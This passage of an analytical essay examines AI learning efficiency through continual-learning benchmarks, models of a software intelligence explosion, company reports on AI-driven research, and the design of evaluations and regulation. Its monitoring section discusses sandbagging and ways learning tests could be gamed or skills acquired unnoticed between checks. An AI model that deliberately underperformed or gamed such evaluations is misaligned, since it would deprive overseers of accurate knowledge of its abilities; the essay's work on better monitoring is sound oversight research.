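A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers these oddities needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

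For average rewards $\bar r^{sf}$ with experience and $\bar r^{sl}$ without it, the gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{sf} - \bar r^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}$$

where $r_{max}$ is the highest possible reward. If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%, because it has achieved a quarter of the improvement that was possible.

The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained only 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often kept mistaken early assumptions despite feedback. In a task about medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had judged it learnable.

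*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents with and without experience, using 100 tasks in each of five fields. It reports that experience helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, excluding tasks where a model failed to produce a valid answer in one of the two conditions. With those tasks included, experience helped in 13.

Guan and colleagues also measured the effects of context and written skills separately for two of the models in three of the fields. The average score was 0.465 without experience, 0.569 with context and feedback alone, and 0.568 when the agent also maintained a library of written skills. Written skills helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats but did not raise the average score. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer scores well. In healthcare, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex improved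 from 32% to 86% on questions that require an exact match, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended questions.

These results also allow a rough comparison between model generations. GPT-4o, from 2024, is far less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7, both from 2026. The averages below cover all five fields and all tasks.

| Model | Score without experience | Improvement with experience | Share of possible improvement |
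|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.210 | 0.070 | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.557 | 0.084 | 19% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.552 | 0.061 | 14% |

The newer models gained about as many points from experience as the old one, but these were a larger share of the points left to gain. Whether models have become better at learning from experience therefore depends on the measure used, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

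#### Whether the gains last

*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer sequences, with 120 tasks of five assignments each. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and a system must pass each one to reach the next. The system keeps its notes from task to task, but its parameters stay fixed. The best system, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of all assignments when it could revise failed work once. It completed all five assignments in 23% of tasks.

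Part of the decline in those figures comes from the scoring, which counts every assignment a system never reaches as failed, so the decline doesn't prove that learning breaks down over time. Among the assignments it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% at the first level, 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't prove that it learned, either, because it was more likely to reach the later levels of tasks that suited it. Testing whether it learned would require erasing the stored knowledge before each task and comparing the results with and without it, an experiment that *Continual Learning Exam* describes but doesn't report.

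Asawa and colleagues have better evidence on retention. They looked separately at the first problem after each change in conditions, where a system can rely only on what it learned before. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no benefit on these problems, so nearly all their gains came from adapting again to each new situation. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well to new information. The test sequences contain only tens of problems, which is short compared with months in a job.

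None of this is much evidence about Patel's scenario, in which a model merges what its copies learn at work, because that would probably require updating the model's weights. These benchmarks' main results also compare AI systems only with each other, so they don't show how far the systems are behind people.

### Is learning efficiency one quantity?

It would be easier to talk about rising efficiency if all these measures rose together, and there is slight evidence that some do. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both ARC-AGI-3 and *Continual Learning Exam*. But Opus 4.7, which scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, gained 19.5% on the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, where it could keep its full history. The harness also matters in professional work. *Continual Learning Exam* ran six models in two harnesses, and their average completion rate with revision was 28% in one and 17% in the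 other.

Some measures of learning efficiency may even conflict. A model that has read trillions of tokens can often learn a new task from a few examples because it already knows so much that is relevant. Pretraining on that much text is very inefficient by human standards, but it may be why the model learns quickly afterwards.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a philosophical reason not to expect a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Both are numerous, and there is no correct way to sort and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, just as plausible, would give a very different result. The choice of formula would matter less if abilities were strongly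 correlated. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, which they call "strange intelligence", so a single number would leave out most of what matters.

Their argument also applies to learning efficiency. As an invented example, suppose system A is 1.5 times as efficient as a person at learning games but only 0.1 times as efficient at learning on the job, while system B is 0.5 and 0.4 times as efficient. If both kinds of learning count equally, A ranks higher, with an average of 0.80 to B's 0.45. If learning on the job counts four times as much, B ranks higher, with an average of 0.42 to A's 0.38.

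Chollet could accept most of this, since his formula already depends on a subjective choice of tasks and weights, but he can't treat the resulting score as a fact about the system alone. The argument also has a limit, because a system that improves at every kind of learning has become more efficient under any choice of weights. The available evidence doesn't show such an improvement. Until it does, anyone who claims that efficiency is rising should specify which kind of learning they mean.

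Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against generalizing from one kind of test. The warning applies to failures as well as to successes such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, so an agent's poor use of its notes doesn't show that it learns badly everywhere. A system that learned very efficiently only in software could still greatly extend its abilities there, even if its average across all tasks was unimpressive.

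| Kind of learning | Latest measurement found | Comparison with people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 12.9 times less text than a standard method for the same loss (Mandal and colleagues) | Llama 3 used over 100,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old hears | Fairly high that small models have improved, low for commercial ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Median of 109% of human testers' scores after two hours of play per game (2021) | About equal on Atari games | Low for current models |
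| On the job, using context | 25.4% of the possible improvement (Asawa and colleagues) | No human score | Moderate that gains are real but limited |
| On the job, using notes | No average benefit beyond context (Guan and colleagues) | No human score | Moderate for the systems tested |
| On the job, using weight updates | Not tested in these benchmarks | Unknown | None |

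## Whether more efficient learning makes AI progress accelerate

Even if AI systems became better at every kind of learning, progress in AI might not accelerate. People who expect acceleration think research depends mainly on how many good researchers there are, so fast-learning machines would remove the main obstacle. Skeptics, including Chollet in his 2017 essay, think the main obstacles are outside the researcher, in computing power, experiments and the time experiments take. Economists have reduced much of this disagreement to a few quantities that are measurable in principle, and in 2026 AI companies published figures relevant to them.

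### When each doubling comes sooner

The standard model, like Ord's, assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the resulting feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought. In this loop, better software supplies more research labor, which improves the software further. Their results depend on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software is from its limits, and whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

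The number that settles the last point is usually written $r$. Let $S$ be the level of software and $R$ all the research effort spent so far. The model is

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \dot{R} = S$$

Doubling the cumulative effort multiplies the software level by $2^r$. The effort at any moment is proportional to the software level, and here equal to it for simplicity. Together the two equations give the growth rate of software:

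$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = r\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
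| 0.7 | 1.35 | 87 months | 321 months |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about a thousand. They take about three years if $r$ is 1.2 and almost 27 years if it is 0.7. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, which is impossible for real software, so the pace also depends on how far software is from its limits.

Ord's equation uses the letter $r$ for a different exponent, equal to $2 - 1/r$ in the notation used here. Both have their threshold at 1, but an $r$ of 0.7 here corresponds to 0.57 in his equation. In terms of the exponents he uses for duplicated work and for ideas that become harder to find, $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$. (The times in the table assume no duplication. With some duplication, the doubling times change more slowly in either direction, but the threshold stays the same.)

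### Estimates of the return to research

If progress is steady, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate $r$ this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure software by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. By one estimate, this efficiency triples every year. The number of researchers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is $\ln 3 / \ln 3$, or 1.

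This puts $r$ exactly on the border, and small changes in the data would move it to either side. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If research effort still triples, those estimates imply quite different returns:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
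| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same growth in efficiency would mean a lower $r$.

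The Forethought papers provide less evidence than the same number of independent papers would. Davidson and Houlden build on an earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Both papers draw heavily on the same set of estimates, published in 2024.

#### Are today's feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also consider the present situation, in which AI does only part of the research. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training hardware stopped growing. Their condition can be written as

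$$r \cdot a \cdot b > 1$$

Here $b$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and $a$ is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further improvement of $r \cdot a \cdot b$ percent. If that is more than 1%, each improvement leads to a larger one.

They define capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On that scale $b$ is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If $r$ is 1, $a$ has to be at least $1/6.5$, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

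The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

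This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own tasks, and labor is only one input to research. If labor accounted for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in labor would raise total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold would also fall to about 7% if algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year. The calculation is therefore better evidence that nobody can tell how close the loop is to the threshold than that it is safely below it.

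Two of the authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Which limits an efficient learner can relieve

These models treat research effort as a single quantity, so they don't show how much an improvement in learning would contribute. Suppose a laboratory has a computing budget $Q$ each month, an experiment costs $c$, and a researcher with human learning efficiency needs $n$ experiments to make one discovery. A researcher who is $e$ times as efficient needs only $n/e$, so the number of discoveries per month is

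$$D = \frac{eQ}{nc}$$

Doubling learning efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling the computing budget. This could matter a great deal for experiments, which used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Final training runs used only 10%. A common reason to doubt that AI researchers would speed up progress much is that a million of them would be waiting for the same machines to run their experiments. More efficient learning would ease that shortage of computing, which faster thinking would not.

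A single improvement in learning would still not make progress accelerate. It would shorten every later doubling by the same factor, so the ratio between one doubling time and the next would stay the same. Learning can change that ratio only if its efficiency keeps rising as the software improves. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the system's efficiency at research also rose by 35% with every doubling, the two effects would exactly cancel, and a steeper rise would make progress accelerate. This assumes that the measure of software doesn't already include the better learning. Over ten doublings, a 35% rise each time compounds to an almost twentyfold increase. As the example of the biased coin showed, no learner can manage with less than a certain amount of experience, and nobody knows whether AI research leaves room for a twentyfold gain.

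The other limits respond to efficient learning in different ways.

| Limit | What a more efficient learner saves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Experiments per discovery | The cost of each experiment |
| Computing for training | Perhaps nothing | The cost of a full-scale run |
| Data | Experience needed for each skill | The need for some relevant experience |
| Elapsed time | Rounds of trial and error | The length of each round |
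| Physical trials | Number of trials | The speed of cells, machines and patients |
| Human review | Examples needed to learn the reviewer's job | People's reasons for checking the work themselves |

#### Time

Suppose a discovery takes 20 one-week experiments, each depending on the one before, and then a ten-week full-scale trial, for a total of 30 weeks. A researcher who learns four times as much from each experiment needs only five of them, but the trial still takes ten weeks, so the total is 15. A fourfold gain in learning has made the research twice as fast. Further gains can save at most the five weeks still spent on experiments.

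*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such delays in a model of the feedback loop. The model separates the strength of the feedback from the time an improvement in capability takes to raise research productivity, so strong feedback could still act slowly. It also allows for part of the potential gain being lost during development. Better learning would shorten a delay that consists of repeated trials, but would hardly shorten a single long training run.

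#### Computing for training

Some of the gains in data efficiency described earlier came from using more computing power on the same text. Where computing power limits research, these methods could slow it down.

A second difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements seem to pay off mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

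where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training computing. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more computing. If real progress resembles this, small experiments may also reveal little about what works in large runs, and even an excellent learner can't extract information that an experiment doesn't contain.

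But this pattern may result from how companies work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories that keep buying more chips have little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Human or AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing might look for them. If so, the past is a poor guide to how much AI could improve on fixed hardware.

#### Data and the spread to other fields

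Much AI research is programming that a computer can check, so even a system that learns inefficiently can get enough practice to become good at it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think it more likely that narrow capabilities will accelerate first, while progress in messier fields stays slow because there is too little data.

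Efficient learning could connect the two. They think a narrow system might discover highly sample-efficient algorithms, as the companies in Patel's account hope, and that these algorithms could then acquire skills in fields with little data. This suggests that learning efficiency may matter less for starting an acceleration than for how many fields it reaches. A system that needs a lot of data might still improve algorithms quickly, but the improvement would probably stay within software, mathematics and similar fields unless something also reduced the need for experience.

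The limits outside the learner can also ease over time, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, but it means a shortage of computing power can delay an acceleration without preventing it.

### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests show what AI systems can do but not how much they speed up AI research. Most of the evidence about any speedup therefore comes from AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish.

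Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At the top level, AI works without people. At the next level down, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at the "leads" level or the one below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude has not reached the top level in any area that Anthropic measured.

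The company derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A systematic bias in the judging would affect the index's level more than its direction, unless the bias changed as the models changed.

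The bigger problem is that a share of work is not a speed. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of a process $s$ times faster, the speedup of the whole process is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, if the tasks Claude leads were not delaying research.

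Anthropic has run into this problem. The company says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code is now the constraint. If writing code had taken 40% of researchers' time and now took an eighth as long, their overall work would go about 1.5 times as fast.

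OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, they had worked less than the people did. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed attempt counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

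OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that its available computing has grown significantly since 2025, so better agents explain at most part of the rise. Agents succeeded at more tasks in July than in January, but more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. Very little of what they produced was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

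One episode in the report indirectly shows how scarce computing is. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing assigned to experiments with them fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI's researchers had been short of ideas, much of that capacity would have stayed idle. They evidently had more experiments to run than machines to run them on, and learning more from each experiment would help most in that situation.

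An experiment by METR provides outside evidence on what agents contribute to research when they work alone. Cunningham and other researchers there had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares the agent to a robot that helps pick apples but soon runs out of low-hanging ones.

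### Better learning, more computing or accumulated skill

None of these measurements shows that AI research has sped up because AI systems learn more efficiently. The measurements have at least two other possible explanations. Companies run far more agents on far more computing than a year ago. They have also trained their models on enormous amounts of programming, so the models may start each task with more of the necessary skill.

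The limited evidence favors these explanations, at least for the first half of 2026. Agents helped most with code and troubleshooting, for which companies have plenty of training data, and least with deciding what to do. The timing also supports these explanations, since Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain in April, while official scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% until July. But the official harness may have hidden earlier gains in learning.

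The NanoGPT result also suggests that agents gained little from their own experiments. A researcher who learned efficiently from each attempt would probably keep finding improvements for longer. An agent that already knew many tricks but learned little from trying them would do well at first and then stop improving. However, an agent that learned well but had few original ideas could plateau in the same way.

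Given the formula for discoveries, counting both discoveries and experiments could distinguish the explanations. If both triple, more computing or more agents is enough to explain the gain. If discoveries triple while experiments increase by only half, each experiment yields twice as many discoveries on average. One would also have to check that the experiments had not become larger or the discoveries smaller.

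A higher yield could still come from accumulated skill, because a researcher who knows more makes better first guesses. To separate skill from learning, a company could give an older and a newer model the same research problem, based on a method the company invented after training both. The newer model has more skill if it starts with better proposals but improves no faster from one experiment to the next, and it is the better learner if both start equally badly and it improves faster. Running each model again with its earlier results erased, as Asawa and colleagues did with other tasks, would show how much of the improvement came from experience.

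Companies could separate the contribution of computing in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. This would be expensive, but using AI labor in place of human labor would reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher is a start, but without a matching count of discoveries, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's agents learn more from each experiment or only run more of them.

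## What monitoring would look like if learning efficiency is the warning sign

Before releasing a new model, AI companies usually test whether it can already do something dangerous, such as help build a biological weapon. These snapshot evaluations measure the skills a system has at one moment, but not how fast it would improve with practice. If learning efficiency is the warning sign, monitoring has to measure how fast a system learns directly.

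### Two systems with the same score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems A and B both score 5% on a test of breaking into a certain type of industrial network, and that 90% counts as mastery. A needs 10,000 relevant examples to reach mastery and B needs 10. Let $s_0$ be the starting score, $m$ the score that counts as mastery, $N$ the number of examples a system needs to get there and $n$ the number it has received. If every example removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, the score is

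$$S(n) = 1 - (1 - s_0)\left(\frac{1-m}{1-s_0}\right)^{n/N}$$

Over the next month, 100 relevant examples become available, perhaps through published reports of break-ins.

| Examples received | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 69% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 7.1% | Nearly 100% |

If the examples arrive at a steady rate, B masters the skill on the third day, while A needs 100 months, or more than eight years. A's gain of two points in the first month is too small for a 100-question test to detect reliably.

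An evaluator who had given each system five examples before release would have seen the difference. Evaluators can therefore easily fix the weakness of a snapshot for skills they think to test, but fixing it is much harder for skills nobody thought of, and open-ended gains would consist largely of those.

A's slow learning is a safeguard only while examples are scarce. If its developer can generate 10,000 examples, or if 100 copies of A each collect 100 and pool them, A also masters the skill within the month. Monitoring therefore has to track both the supply of relevant experience and the speed of learning. Most current language models keep their parameters fixed after release, so B would have to receive its ten examples in its context or its notes. Any user with those examples could then give B the skill for as long as B kept them.

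The example also shows that a fixed test schedule can be frequent enough for slow learners but far too infrequent for fast ones. If $a$ examples arrive each month and the next test is $\tau$ months away, a system that still needs $N$ examples to learn a skill can have it unnoticed for up to $\tau - N/a$ months. With tests every six months, B could have the skill for 5.9 months before anyone checked, while A would go through 16 tests with slowly rising scores before acquiring it.

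### What to measure

| Measurement | Who could do it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curves on unpublished tasks | Independent evaluators | Train on similar tasks to look faster, or make the model underperform to look slower |
| All the experience behind a skill | The developer, with an auditor to check | Leave out synthetic data or practice on related tasks |
| Retention after deployment | The developer, or outsiders with ordinary customer accounts | Switch off memory for known evaluators |
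| Transfer to untrained domains | Evaluators who invent the domains after training ends | Train quietly on the domains that evaluators are likely to choose |

A learning curve gives a series of scores, for example after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples, instead of one final score. The tasks have to be unpublished, so that the model can't rely on what it remembers about them from training. According to AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize argued that when Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon, what it learned while playing could not be cleanly separated from what it remembered, because its training data already contained material about the game.

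The harness and its memory also have to stay the same from one test to the next. Otherwise a monitor could mistake a change of harness for better learning, as Astra's two scores show. But a harness that never changes may become much worse than the ones customers use, and its results would then understate what the system can do for them. The best solution seems to be reporting two series of results, one with a fixed harness and one with the best harness generally available.

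Companies have a reason to prepare their models for a learning test when a high score is good publicity. If the test is used as an alarm and a high score brings legal duties, they also have a reason to make their models underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests countermeasures against sandbagging for this reason and raises the possibility of private benchmarks. A learning test would probably need protection against both practices, since the same company might want a high score for its advertising and a low one for its regulator.

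An evaluator can count the examples it gives a model, but counting all of the model's experience is harder because only the developer knows what was in the training data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows what a full count looks like. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. Large language models score far higher on ARC-AGI-1, but Vakde considers the test unsolved for data efficiency if those models are excluded, along with any method that relies on large amounts of synthetic data or on human assumptions built into the design.

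A developer could make its count of training examples look small by training on text that another model generated, because the count would leave out the examples used to train that other model. An auditor would therefore need the training records as well as the total. The count of new examples matters more, though, for deciding how often to retest a finished model.

Outsiders could test retention with invented information. For example, an evaluator could make up a file format, teach it to a deployed system through an ordinary account, and check a month later whether the system can still use it. If a copy that works for a different customer can use it too, the company is pooling what its copies learn, as in Patel's scenario. The test is inexpensive, and evaluators could repeat it with every new release.

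Testing for transfer requires domains the developer could not have prepared for. Evaluators could invent one after training ends, such as an accounting system for a fictional country with its own laws. They would then compare the number of examples a model needs there with the number it needs in programming, which it has practiced extensively. A model that needs few examples in both is closer to the learner the theory describes. Such domains are expensive to make, and each is of little use once a developer has seen it.

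Evaluators also need funding. In March 2025, ARC Prize recommended that the White House support a variety of independent evaluation organizations and set up a federal hub for AI benchmarking. It reports that both ideas became part of the US AI Action Plan.

### ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor described it as a possible "canary in the coalmine" that would warn when true AGI arrived. Chollet was more cautious in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. He said that solving the games properly, without brute force or training on millions of similar games, takes the ingredients of human intelligence "on a very small scale". Learning a game takes five or ten minutes, whereas a person keeps learning for decades. A near-perfect score would therefore be a step in the right direction but not proof of human-level ability. ARC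 Prize also said at launch that a saturated test would not prove that AGI had arrived.

Scores went from below 1% to nearly perfect in less than six months, mostly in the eight weeks after July 9. An alarm that responds only to a near-perfect score would have left no time to prepare. An alarm set at 10% would have gone off on July 24, with Claude Opus 5, 40 days before Astra's result. But it would also have responded to any improvement that came only from training for the format.

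ARC Prize (2025) calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark to pinpoint when, in late 2024, AI went beyond pure memorization. ARC Prize also credits its earlier tests with having "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". These are the foundation's judgments of its own work. Even if they are right, pinpointing a change as it happens is different from warning of it in advance.

#### If each test leads to another

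After Astra's result, the foundation turned to its next tests, which may cover recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. This fits ARC Prize's stated mission of building benchmarks that "highlight the remaining gap" between AI and people. The policy is sensible for research but a problem for a warning system, because the response to every warning is to build another test.

One possible defense is that a pass never meant much and only a failure was informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in March a skeptic gave a 20% chance that the next leading models would learn as efficiently outside games as in them. Suppose also that models with this general ability would have a 90% chance of passing ARC-AGI-3, and models without it a 30% chance. A failure then lowers that 20% to about 3%, and a pass raises it to 43%. Anyone who found the low scores of spring 2026 reassuring therefore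 has to find the high scores of September at least somewhat worrying.

The defense works only for a test that nearly every model would pass. If every model with the general ability would pass, and so would 95% of those without it, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to only 21%. But a skeptic with these expectations would have predicted a pass with 96% confidence. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from AI, so it can't use this defense.

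Passes on a series of tests can still serve together as a warning, even if none is decisive, because each removes a reason to think that AI systems learn badly. But the next tests may come too late. A system that passes a test of recursive self-improvement can already improve itself, so the test would confirm this ability rather than give advance warning of it.

#### What a commitment in advance would contain

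An alarm is worth more if people decide beforehand what they will do when it goes off. A useful commitment would specify:

- the test, its version and the harness;
- the score that counts, chosen before any system has reached it;
- an independent organization that runs the test;
- the action that follows and the deadline for it;
- the evidence that would end the action.

For example, a company could commit to act if a model, running in the harness its customers use, masters half of a set of unpublished professional tasks from ten or fewer examples each. The company would then have 30 days to repeat its tests of dangerous skills, measuring learning curves, and it would not let copies of the model pool what they learn until an outside evaluator had published the results. Skeptics could also name in advance the result that would change their minds. Marcus's bet with Brundage comes close, although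 no safety measures depend on its outcome.

Existing commitments are often vaguer. In OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, the highest capability level is *Critical*. A system reaches it for AI self-improvement by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by producing a new generation of models about five times as fast as before. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement and that the company judges for itself whether it has reached the threshold. It also calls a fivefold speedup too permissive and notes that Anthropic used a twofold one. The post proposes that companies halt when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half of the time on tasks that take people two months.

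This proposal is far more specific, and using an outside judge is a clear improvement. But it would require a set of tasks that each take a person two months, and such tasks are slow and expensive to produce. It also measures what a system can do, not how it gained that ability, so a better result could come from either better learning or more training.

Companies can also weaken a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it changed its rules so that it might release even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, notes that the new version also left open how the company would respond to Critical capabilities.

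Even so, a threshold set in advance did produce a public warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement came almost four weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and it concerned a dangerous skill that the model already had.

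### What existing rules track

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does so.

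One of these criteria is close to learning efficiency. As quoted in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), it requires the Commission to consider evaluations of a model's capabilities, including its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The criterion gives no number and doesn't specify how much experience the learning may take. *Catastrophic Liability* says more generally that, apart from model size and the number of business users, it is unclear what would lead the Commission to classify a model in this way.

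The presumption about computing is a poor fit if learning efficiency is the warning sign. A company that found a much more efficient way to train models might produce a very capable one with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which the presumption would not cover. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* that gains in computing efficiency and new training methods were already straining the rule before it took effect, and that the search for alternatives had begun.

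The Commission's research service has published studies of possible alternatives by outside experts, which do not represent the Commission's own position. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one measure of capability,

$$C = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The weights come from a statistical method that finds the patterns in which scores rise and fall together. A model has high-impact capabilities if $C$ reaches the level of a reference model, for which Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration. They want to update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. But the formula contains only final scores, so systems A and B would get the same result if their other scores also matched.

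*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring learning. It proposes testing models in four areas, including "Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction". The tests are meant to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, not whether it is dangerous, and the framework deliberately sets no numerical thresholds.

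#### The Code of Practice

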